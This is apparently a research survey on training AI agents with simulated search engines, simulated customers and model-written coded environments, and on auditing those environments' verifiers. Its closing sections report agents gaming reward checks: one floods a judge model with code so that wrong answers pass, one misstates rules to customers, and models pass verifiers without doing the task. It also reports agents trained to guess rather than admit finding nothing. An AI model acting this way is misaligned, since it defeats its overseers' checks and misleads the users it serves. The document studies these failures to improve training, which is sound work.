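The agent trained in fictional worlds, with the simulated engine, learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per attempt. The other agent dropped to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough information. Both agents cut their searches from about 5 to 3.5 per attempt. WideSearch rewards complete tables, which favours an agent that reads whole pages. On questions with short answers, reading whole pages might only waste time. The team ran no fictional worlds without the withholding instructions, so the benefit of invented facts can't be separated from the benefit of harder search results.

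*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner test of invented facts because no language model writes its worlds. Rules generate fictional people, their relationships and a short article about each person. Questions follow chains such as "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice", and a logic program computes the answers. The agents search the articles with an ordinary retrieval system. Kabra and colleagues trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions, and trained the same models on the same number of real Wikipedia questions with otherwise identical settings.

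All four models improved on six real search benchmarks after training in the fictional worlds. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the multi-step benchmark HotpotQA rose from 44.2 to 64.1. Wikipedia training produced better results on benchmarks built from the same 2018 Wikipedia, but its advantage shrank on newer benchmarks and disappeared for the Qwen models.

One pair of benchmarks contains matching questions about real and invented things. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.6 on the real version and 15.6 on the invented one, which suggests that memory helped it on the real version. After fictional training, it scored 39.1 on the real version and 40.6 on the invented one, whereas Wikipedia training kept the gap or widened it. But Phi-4-mini's gap grew slightly even after fictional training, from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

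Fictional worlds can also contain shortcuts. When Kabra and colleagues added questions with rare identifying details, agents learned to find the right article by pasting the whole question into a single search. They stopped breaking questions into steps, and their scores on real benchmarks fell.

In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) also train agents without the live web, but they use real pages instead of invented facts. Their "virtual world" is a private copy of about 32 million web pages with its own search engine. A language model writes a question from a page, and the team then deletes that page from the copy, so the agent has to find the answer elsewhere. Deleting the page does not stop an agent from answering from memory.

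Training used 73.2 million searches and page visits, which would have cost $59,000 to $243,000 through commercial services. Gathering the extra pages cost about $220 in search fees. The 4-billion-parameter agent was tested with live search on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require research, and its score rose from 55.6% to 71.3% during this training. AgentCPM-Explore, an agent of the same size trained on the live web, scored 63.9%, and its developers blamed unstable online tools for much of the noise in their rewards. The two projects differed in much more than the search engine, but the result supports the idea that live search is a poor training environment even when simulated facts play no part.

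Qu and colleagues criticise ZeroSearch for losing the detail of real pages, and *SearchGym* (2026) calls ZeroSearch's approach often insufficient for long, complex tasks. Both were promoting alternatives, but the criticism is plausible. ZeroSearch's agents read snippets of about 30 words and cannot open pages, and for the 7-billion-parameter base model, its advantage over Google came mainly from simple one-step questions.

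### What agents carry into real search

None of these studies measured whether agents kept false beliefs from a simulator or trusted real search results too readily after training with one. Good scores on real search are weak evidence that agents avoided these problems, because the test questions seldom depend on the details that a simulator got wrong. To test directly for false beliefs, researchers could save the false statements that a simulator made during training and ask the agent about them with search switched off, before and after training. An agent trained on live search would serve as a control.

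The closest evidence comes from agents trained on real text. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection and left the true source in place. With eight copies, agents abandoned 58 to 73% of the answers they had previously got right. Search-R1's released 7-billion-parameter agent switched to the false answer in 66% of cases, compared with 61% for the model it was trained from.

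Reinforcement learning also made agents less willing to admit that they had found nothing. On questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted, a model declined to answer 47% of the time before training and 3 to 14% afterwards. Invented documents cannot be the cause, since these agents trained on real ones. The reward is a better explanation. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*λ*, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds

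*λ* / (1 + *λ*)

Ordinary search training sets *λ* to 0, so any guess is worth making. ZeroSearch's reward also makes any guess worthwhile, because a wrong answer never scores less than a refusal.

Fictional worlds do more to keep an agent from relying on memory than to keep it from trusting the simulator too much, because the simulator's statements are supposed to be true within the fiction and the agent is right to believe them. The Qwen team's version also doesn't fully separate the fiction from real facts. Its 2029 smartphone ranking uses real brand names, so it could still teach an agent something false about a real company.

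Agents can learn more caution from training that includes false claims. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned agents on examples of checking a claim against its source, then trained them with reinforcement learning in altered collections, with a penalty for wrong answers. With eight copies of the false claim, these agents gave up 29 to 31% of their correct answers. A simulated search engine could produce conflicting claims when instructed, but neither ZeroSearch nor the Qwen team describes using one that way.

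## Simulated users

For an agent that books train tickets, the environment includes the customer as well as the reservation system. The agent's messages to the customer are actions, and the customer's replies are observations. The customer's hidden state consists of what they want, what they know and what they have already said. Few developers can hire people to play the customer thousands of times, so developers usually use a language model instead.

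### A customer with hidden instructions

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) established the usual setup with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, GPT-4 played a customer based on a short description that the agent never saw. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money. GPT-4 wrote the customer's messages one at a time, without seeing the agent's tool calls, and ended the conversation with a stop marker.

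An ordinary program runs the tools, so no model invents their replies. The reward is

*r* = *r*_action · *r*_output

where *r*_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and *r*_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact the customer needed. Yao and colleagues revised each description until it allowed only one correct final database.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools. When the agent asks about the signal, the model playing the customer checks a mock phone, and a program supplies the answer.

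Developers can also train agents on the conversations and rewards that this set-up produces. Some pipelines start with the tool calls. Barres and colleagues describe APIGen-MT as planning a chain of dependent calls and then having models act out a conversation that leads to them.

### People and models on the same tasks

For the largest comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, solved 63.6% of tasks with the human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate with any of them was 77.8%.

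Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a smaller study on 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50.0% with GPT-4o as the customer. The 50.0% is a result of the design, because the researchers chose three tasks at each simulated success rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of 20. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people and never in simulation. The way the tasks were chosen exaggerates this gap, because a task that fails five times in a row will sometimes succeed on a sixth attempt, even with the same simulated customer.

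Their test of different customer models does not have this problem. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Both studies also compared how the customers wrote.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o as customer | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
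| contain a polite phrase (retail only) | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | Zhou and colleagues |
| ask a question | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | Zhou and colleagues |

Findings on message length differ between studies. Seshadri and colleagues found similar average message lengths for people and GPT-4o, but in *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message and real users 12.8.

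Simulated customers are also more patient than human ones. In one of Zhou and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, whereas GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for being unsure and approved a different change in the meantime. Prompting simulated customers to be less patient may not be enough to make them realistic. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a Google study of 4,146 shopping conversations in which simulated shoppers remained unrealistic even when prompted to quit if they got too annoyed.

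The human results need some caution because the participants were acting out a task card. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and attributed the failure to the customer alone in 62.2% and 40.0% of them, respectively. Real customers can be vague, but they have no task card to misread, so role-playing mistakes probably account for part of the difference in success. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by having GPT-5 screen out careless role-playing.

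An agent's success rate also varies between groups of human users, so simulated users have no single human rate to match. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

### Where the manners come from

The models that play customers have usually had extensive training as assistants, which rewards complete, clear and agreeable answers. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a prompt could override that training. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time. In another, the assistant suggested a different topic, and GPT-4o accepted in 29% of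 cases. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

These habits can survive retraining. Naous and colleagues fine-tuned models on the user's side of 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real users' messages better. An 8-billion-parameter model that started as an assistant reached 27.25, while the same model without assistant training reached 15 or less. A 1-billion-parameter assistant did better than the larger assistant, at 18.45.

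Simulated users are cooperative partly because of their prompts. *InfoPO* (2026) reproduces prompts for simulated users in agent training, including one with the instruction to give "complete and accurate information when answering". A model that follows this instruction will be easier to help than most people.

### A question the agent never has to ask

Suppose our train customer wants two seats to Lyon on Friday, one of them for a child, and will pay at most €80. A simulated customer might open with "Hello! I'd like two seats to Lyon on Friday, one adult and one child, for no more than €80 in total. Thank you!" The agent books the seats and earns a reward of 1.

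A person might write "need 2 seats to lyon friday". The same agent books two adult seats for €110 and scores 0. It should have asked whether both passengers were adults, and the person would have replied "no, one's 6".

If the agent makes four attempts at this task and asks about the passengers in only one, all four earn 1 with the talkative customer, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't encourage asking. With the terse customer, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the attempt that asked gets an advantage of +1.73. The simulated customer never says anything false, but training with it leaves out the situations in which the agent needs to ask.

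Transcripts also show simulated customers revealing more than real ones. In a task about returning an air purifier, one of Zhou and colleagues' participants gave only a name and a postcode when asked for identification, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the customer, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number and finished in three turns. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested a fixed agent with seven different models as the customer. In successful conversations with customers who revealed too much, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. Reinforcement learning would reward the agent just as highly for doing less, although the study did not train an agent to see whether it got worse at asking for information.

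Agents trained on long simulated answers can sometimes handle a real user's short ones. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested an agent that finds and moves objects and can ask the user which object they mean. It was trained with simulated users whose answers averaged 30.2 words, while the real person's averaged 4.3. The agent completed 27 of 50 tasks with the person and 29 with the simulated user. The difference came mainly from tasks in which the person's answer did not fully distinguish the target from similar objects nearby.

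### The customer's mistakes on the agent's record

Simulated customers also break the instructions they are given. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both sides. They counted an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

| Domain | Conversations | With any customer error | With a critical customer error |
|---|---|---|---|
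| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Phone support | 50 | 16% | 6% |

In one airline conversation, the model playing the customer was instructed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but it accepted other flights instead. The AI agent did as the customer asked, so it was bound to fail.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks. Assuming every critical error led to a reward of 0, simulated customers caused roughly 46% of the retail failures and 30% of the airline failures. The retail figure is close to the 40% that Seshadri and colleagues found with a different agent. Yao and colleagues traced only four of 40 failures to the customer's side, but they counted only typos and ambiguities in the instructions. When a simulated customer approved the wrong lamp without checking its features, they attributed the failure to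 the agent, arguing that real customers make such mistakes too and that a good agent should cope with them.

This argument doesn't cover a customer who ends the conversation too soon. The retail rules require the agent to list the details of a change and get a clear "yes" before making it. In three of the 50 retail conversations, the model playing the customer said yes and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the change and received a reward of 0 despite following the rules. An agent that changed the order without asking would have passed, because the reward checks the database and not whether the customer agreed.

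If these errors were random, they would only slow learning, as *Rate or Fate?* showed for random verifier errors. But this one affects only agents that ask for confirmation, so it creates an incentive for them to stop asking during reinforcement learning. Barres and colleagues did not train agents, so it is not yet known whether an error in 6% of conversations is enough to teach them to skip confirmation.

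### Limits, personas and real conversations

The customer made fewer errors when it had tools, as the phone-support row shows, but Barres and colleagues did not try the tools in the airline and retail tasks, so part of the improvement may come from the subject matter. They also had no human callers for comparison. In all eight remaining errors, the customer ended the conversation with a transfer marker too early. A program could prevent this by ignoring the marker until the agent has made the transfer.

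Other limits control what the customer reveals. *InfoPO* rewrote the τ²-bench guidelines so that the customer gives only the information the current step requires. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) directly controls how much of the customer's information reaches the agent. It had first tried simulators with 20 and 120 billion parameters, but neither was consistently better for training the agent.

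Personas have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the average error in predicting the agent's success with people grew from 0.18 to 0.29. Seshadri and colleagues gave GPT-4o names and cities from particular countries, which cut this error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), one of the three base models came closest to the human success rate without a persona.

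Models trained on real users' messages write much more like people, but their effect on an assistant's measured success is harder to interpret. When Naous and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with their trained model as the simulated user in maths and coding conversations, the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted the same tasks. Their model also left out more of the required information and often added demands of its own, so these errors may explain some of the drop.

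Zhou and colleagues tested this model and three others built to imitate people, and the agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with humans. They attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. One of the four was a version of HumanLM, which was rated the most human-like in a study with 111 participants in *HumanLM* (2026). On Zhou and colleagues' index of similarity to real customers, this version scored 46.9 out of 100, while the best general-purpose model scored 76.0. The HumanLM version specialises in opinions, so customer service was outside its specialty.

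Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Judge models scored each assistant from 0 to 100 in conversations with the simulator it had trained with. The researchers also compared each assistant with the untrained one on WildBench, a benchmark made from real requests, and had 283 people use some of the assistants for writing tasks.

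| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with that user, before and after | Wins over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 68.5 → 88.5 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompted, after a real opening message | 63.3 → 86.8 | 59.9% | – |
| Prompted, with a random persona | 63.1 → 83.8 | 61.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

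Every assistant gained 20 to 24 points with the simulated user it trained with, so the training scores did not predict which assistant people would prefer. People judged the assistant trained with the plain prompted model to be no better than the untrained one. Adding real opening messages and personas recovered part of the difference on WildBench. A larger model helped only when it was fine-tuned on real messages.

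WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator because both draw on the same collection of conversations, but the study with people does not have this bias. The benefit was largest in creative writing. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference in maths or coding, where the right answer depends little on the user. Their assistants had no tools and never had to uncover a customer's hidden budget.

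*MIMESIS* (2026) comes closer to agent work. It trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and 13 patterns of realistic behaviour, then used it to train agents in eight environments. These agents outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine user models that neither group had trained with. Because all nine were simulators, the result shows that the agents' skills transfer between simulated users, but it doesn't show that they transfer to people.

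Realistic simulated users have become much cheaper. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), 100 usable conversations cost $0.11 with a small model trained to act as a user and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But real conversations still scored 28.2% higher than the small model's on naturalness and 8.0% higher on covering the task.

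## Environments that a model writes as code

A model that simulates a tool, a search engine or a customer writes a new reply at every turn. When a model instead writes the environment once, as code, a fact such as the number of free seats on a train is stored in a database table.

Two projects produced such environments in bulk. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model (AWM), a set of 1,000 environments with an average of 35 tools each. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) built 191 environments in *EnvScaler*, which later supplied the test steps for EnvSimBench.

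### From a description to a running program

AWM starts with what users want to do. GPT-5 expands 100 popular website names into 1,000 scenarios, such as a restaurant booking service, and writes ten tasks for each. It then designs a database that holds everything those tasks need and fills it with sample records. It lists the tools next, then writes the program behind them, which averages about 2,000 lines. In the train example, the task "book three seats" would lead to a table of trains with a seat count, a table of bookings, and a tool that should update both tables.

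GPT-5 also writes a verifier for each task, a function that compares the database before and after an attempt and reports the relevant changes, along with written criteria for success. During training, GPT-5 reads this report and the transcript, then labels the attempt as completed (reward 1), partly completed (0.1), an agent error (0) or an environment error (0). A malformed tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

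The tests during generation mostly check that the code runs. When a part crashes, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. AWM accepts a database if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, and it accepts a program if the server starts and can list its tools, so a booking tool that never lowers the seat count would pass. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this process catches crashes but not errors of logic.

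EnvScaler works in the opposite order, writing the program first and the tasks last. Models infer themes from existing collections of tool-use tasks, plan the stored data, rules and tools, and write the code. Two agents then test the program. The first cannot see the code and calls the tools, sometimes making deliberate mistakes such as trying to delete a file that doesn't exist. The second reads the code, the reply and the change in the stored data, and judges whether the tool behaved as it should. EnvScaler discards any environment that passes fewer than 85 of 100 rounds.

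This test is stricter than AWM's but still fairly loose. An EnvScaler environment has 18.6 tools on average, so each tool gets about five calls, and a program with two completely broken tools would usually pass.

For each surviving environment, a model writes starting data, a task to suit the data, and a checklist of conditions that the final data must meet. It turns each condition into a small function, and the reward is the share of functions that return "true". Song and colleagues chose not to compare attempts with a fixed sequence of calls, because a task can have several right solutions. Their pipeline has no step that confirms the task can be solved.

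*VULCAN* turns 232 tools into 14 executable environments, using schemas that list each tool's inputs and outputs. The schemas don't specify which stored records a call changes, so a model still has to guess, as o4-mini did in Simia, but in VULCAN the guess becomes a permanent part of the program.

### What the agents gained

Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model in 140 of their environments, then trained it by reinforcement learning in the other 51. Its score rose from 28.9% to 41.9% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and from 38.2% to 44.8% on τ-bench. Fine-tuning on the environments most similar to the test gave about the same result as using the least similar ones, so the agent probably learned general habits of tool use.

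Wang and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning alone in 526 AWM environments. They also made the most direct comparison between these coded environments and ones that GPT-5 simulates turn by turn, using the same tasks and tools. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks, the last of which uses real online services.

| Training environment and source of the reward | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
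|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 plays the environment | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| AWM, judge reads the transcript only | 55.5 | 26.4 | 10.6 |
| AWM, verifier code only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| AWM, judge reads the transcript and the verifier's report | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |

With the full reward, AWM's agents beat those trained in the turn-by-turn simulator at all three model sizes and on all three benchmarks, though in one case by a single task. With a judge that read only the transcript, each group won four of the nine comparisons and one was a tie. Most of AWM's benefit therefore seems to come from having a database that a verifier can inspect, rather than from better replies to the agent. The evidence is limited, because many of the differences are only a few points.

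EnvScaler's agent did best on τ²-bench and worst on BFCL. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks EnvScaler started from may overlap with τ²-bench. The results also depend on the test set-up. In Song and colleagues' tests, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 28.9% on BFCL's multi-turn problems, and EnvScaler's agent scored 13 points higher. In Wang and colleagues' tests, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 43.9% on the same problems and EnvScaler's agent scored 45.0%.

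### One mistake in every attempt

A program's state does not drift, but a fault in the code affects every attempt that reaches it until a developer fixes it. AWM's longest runs had 96 updates with 1,024 attempts each, or about 190 attempts per environment and 30 per task.

The harm depends on how the fault is spread across attempts. An impossible task mostly wastes computing time under GRPO, which learns nothing when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. EnvScaler used REINFORCE++, which in its basic form compares each attempt with the whole batch. An attempt at an impossible task then scores below average, and the update discourages everything the agent did, including the correct steps. EnvScaler's partial credit adds another problem, because attempts at an impossible task can still earn different rewards depending on which of the achievable conditions they meet.

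A fault that favours wrong attempts, such as the stuck seat count, is worse, and a verifier written by the same model may not catch those attempts. If the model overlooked the seat limit when it wrote the program, it could easily write a verifier that counts four rows in the bookings table and passes the attempt.

### Checking a program that has no original

Researchers could test the simulators of ALFWorld and SciWorld by replaying the agent's actions in the real environment. Most model-written environments don't copy a real system, so developers have to check each one against its own tasks and rules.

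One way to check an environment is to run a reference solution, a sequence of actions that should solve the task, and confirm that the verifier passes it. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) searched for such sequences for 6,842 tasks on 500 model-written websites. They found one for only 48.6% of the tasks at first, and for 94.8% after automatic checks and repairs.

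A task can have a working solution that an agent could not find. On the unrepaired websites, human testers completed 36.9% of tasks. Simple rule-based repairs raised the share of tasks with a solution to 53.2%, but human success fell to 27.2%. *Environment Duels* (2026) found the same problem in three test cases, drawn from 90 model-made environments with four random starting points each. All nine models had failed these cases without a hint. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then read the source code, which can reveal facts the player never sees, and found winning moves that worked on replay. Both models still judged all three cases invalid, and a manual check confirmed this.

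A reference solution written by the program's author can also contain the author's misunderstanding. In the faulty train program, three bookings succeed and the verifier passes them, so the check does not reveal the fault.

The agent's success rate is a poor substitute for this check. *GenEnv* rewards its task generator most when the agent passes half of a batch, so a batch of half trivial and half impossible tasks would earn the full reward. GenEnv also accepts an attempt as valid training data if it is well formed and its checker runs without an error, even though the checker may be wrong.

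Developers can also confirm that an empty or wrong attempt fails. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance project, turns each reference solution into several test attempts. The verifier must reject near misses, which leave out one step or change one value to a neighbouring one, and accept attempts that add a harmless lookup. *Veritas* also deletes one check from the verifier at a time to see whether any test attempt exposes the gap.

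Even the official verifiers of τ²-bench, a well-known benchmark, often failed these tests. Of the verifiers for its 146 airline and banking tasks, 89 passed every test. Another 33 accepted at least one near miss, and those 33 caught 53% of near misses on average. On 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing received a full score. The reference solution changes no records in those tasks, presumably because the agent should refuse the request, and the verifier has nothing else to check.

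Near misses reveal only faults similar to the ones someone thought to test. An attempt that leaves out a booking does not test what happens when an agent makes one too many. A model that overlooked the seat limit when writing the program is likely to overlook it again when it invents wrong attempts.

Rules that must always hold, called invariants, can be checked without a solution. For the train, seats sold plus seats left must equal the number of seats. A program can test this after every call, and it would catch the stuck count at the first booking. In the repaired websites, a model still proposes each change to the database, but a program rejects any change that breaks an invariant. Without this step, the rate of rule-breaking changes rose from 2.8% to 14.3%, and the trained agent's success rate fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

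Another useful invariant is that nothing outside the task should change. According to *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), the Agent-Diff system grades business software tasks this way. Some designs make the rules easier to test thoroughly. For example, AutoWebWorld, described in the survey by Li and colleagues, models a website as a fixed set of states and transitions, so a program can list the possible paths. Someone still has to think of each invariant, and it misses any error that doesn't break it, such as selling a child's ticket at the adult fare.

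Developers can find some errors without knowing the right answer in advance by comparing two independently written versions. If two models write the train program from the same description, one version may refuse the fourth booking while the other accepts it, and a developer can look into the difference. But the comparison misses mistakes that both versions share, and the 349-model study of correlated errors suggests there would be many of them. Differences can also come from a vague description, such as one that doesn't say whether a cancelled seat goes back on sale at once.

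Neither AWM nor EnvScaler makes this comparison. In AWM, GPT-5 wrote the tasks, the database, the program and the verifier, and judged the attempts. EnvScaler's testers, GPT-4.1-mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, came from the same families as the models that wrote the code.

AWM's two sources of evidence are the transcript and the verifier's report, and each can be used to correct some of the other's errors. In one case, an agent created a duplicate event and added a session to the duplicate instead of the original. Every call succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the verifier's report showed that the original event had not changed. In another case, the verifier found no change in the database and would have failed a correct attempt, but the judge passed it based on the transcript.

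Another check is to have an agent try to pass the verifier without doing the task. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites a study in which leading models did this on 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks (16%), given only the task description. The paper's own method adds unwanted changes, such as a duplicate record, to an attempt and checks whether the verifier still passes it. Finding no loopholes is weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because reinforcement learning will test it with far more attempts.

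Human auditors can recognise a misunderstanding that several models share, but they are slow and also miss things. The *Veritas* paper reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3%. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 chosen tasks still accepted wrong patches. AWM has 10,000 tasks, about six times as many as those developers screened.

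### What the audits found

Audits have measured three kinds of fault, which are tasks that cannot be solved, wrong attempts that pass, and correct attempts that fail.

| What the audit covered | Author | Fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM environments | GPT-5 | Unsolvable tasks | 11.5–14% |
| EnvScaler environments | GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 | Unsolvable tasks | 47–57% |
| 500 websites, before and after repair | Language model | Unsolvable tasks | 51.4%, then 5.2% |
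| τ²-bench, 146 tasks | Benchmark developers | Tasks that pass an empty attempt | 16% |
| τ²-bench, 146 tasks | Benchmark developers | Other tasks that pass a near miss | 23% |
| Verifiers for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks | GLM-5.2 | Correct solutions not accepted | 55% |
| 150 failed attempts from five computer-use benchmarks | Benchmark developers | Wrongly failed | 15.3% |

For the first two rows, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 examine a sample of 100 environments. The two judges found at least one bug in 74% and 83% of AWM's environments, and in 88% and 83% of EnvScaler's. Many of the bugs were minor. Wang and colleagues inspected AWM's bugs by hand and traced 44% to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. The figures for unsolvable tasks are rough, since the judges differed by ten points on EnvScaler. The comparison also comes from the developers of a rival system.

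Song and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate how well the tools in EnvScaler's programs matched their descriptions, worked correctly and handled bad inputs, and it gave high marks, averaging above 8.5 on each scale. In Wang and colleagues' later audit, the same model judged 46.8% of the tasks to be blocked. Both results can be right, because each tool may do what its description says while the task needs a record or a tool that the environment doesn't have.

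Unsolvable tasks can also be mistaken for hard ones. During training, the 8-billion-parameter agent never solved 23.7% of AWM's tasks, and Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the tasks are difficult. If unsolvable tasks were as common in the training set as in the sample, they could account for about half of the tasks the agent never solved.

Wang and colleagues tested the stability of AWM's judge by having it score each of 100 attempts five times. At least one of the five verdicts differed from the majority for 9.2% of attempts with GPT-5.1 as the judge, and for 23.7% with an open Qwen model. They did not measure how often AWM's reward passes a wrong attempt, and the stability figures don't show this, because a judge could make the same mistake all five times.

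The most careful evidence on model-written verifiers comes from *Veritas*. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 write a verifier from a task and its starting state, with no solution to look at, and compared its verdicts with official ones on attempts whose official verdicts had passed their checks. They used Cohen's *κ*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

*κ* = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*)

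Here *p_o* is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts agree, and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Missing verdicts counted as errors. The best set-up scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. When the same model ran in seven ordinary coding agents, its scores on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, so the results depended heavily on the instructions and tools around the model.

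The generated verifiers erred mostly by rejecting correct work, whereas the official ones more often accepted wrong work. One generated verifier rejected a correct airline booking with a free bag because it lacked the rule tying baggage allowance to membership. *Veritas* tells the model to check outcomes and to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong results. Without this guidance, the model wrote more checks, and agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25.

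A verifier that is too strict usually harms training less than one that is too lenient, as in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The *Veritas* results may be optimistic, because most of the test attempts were constructed and real attempts may be harder to judge. On the other hand, where an official verifier was too lenient, a stricter generated one was marked down for correct judgments.

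To find which defects do the most damage, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues reintroduced one type at a time into their repaired websites and retrained a small agent. Wrong or placeholder text was the most common defect and often did little harm. Missing submit buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but lowered the agent's success the most. Faulty database updates also did serious damage because they corrupted the reward.

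The repairs also helped outside the generated websites. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, an agent trained on unrepaired websites scored 29.6%. Training on repaired websites raised the score to 37.2%, and adding rewards for checked intermediate progress raised it to 43.8%. These agents had fewer than 10 million parameters and learned almost everything from the environment, so the effect may be smaller for a large language model.

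### Faulty environments that shaped a model

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark paper from Meta, reports that an agent learned to exploit a flaw in its training environment. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning with the benchmark's own verifier as the reward. In search tasks, where a correct attempt makes only one change, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into that change. The text overwhelmed a judge model that did part of the verification, and the judge passed wrong attempts. An extra check on the style of the text stopped the exploit. The flaw was in how the judge model assessed the text, and the paper does not attribute it to model-written code.

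*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in a customer-support environment at Uber. At first, a program set the reward by comparing only the final state of the records with curated answers. In about 40% of the attempts that earned a reward, the agent had misrepresented a constraint, such as a rule or limit that applied to the case. The program could not detect this because it ignored what the agent told the customer. The team added checks for forbidden values, extra records, and claims that the tools' replies don't support. Here too, nothing suggests that a model wrote the faulty check.

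In AWM, a model wrote the environment but people designed the format rule, which gives −1 to an agent that lists the available tools, finds none that fits and stops there. After training, the 8-billion-parameter agent's score on BFCL's hallucination tests, which include requests that no available tool can meet, fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues name the format rule as the likely cause. The scores of the smaller and larger agents barely changed.

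*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites a controlled experiment that made half of the training verifiers too permissive, which lowered the agent's true capability by 7 points.
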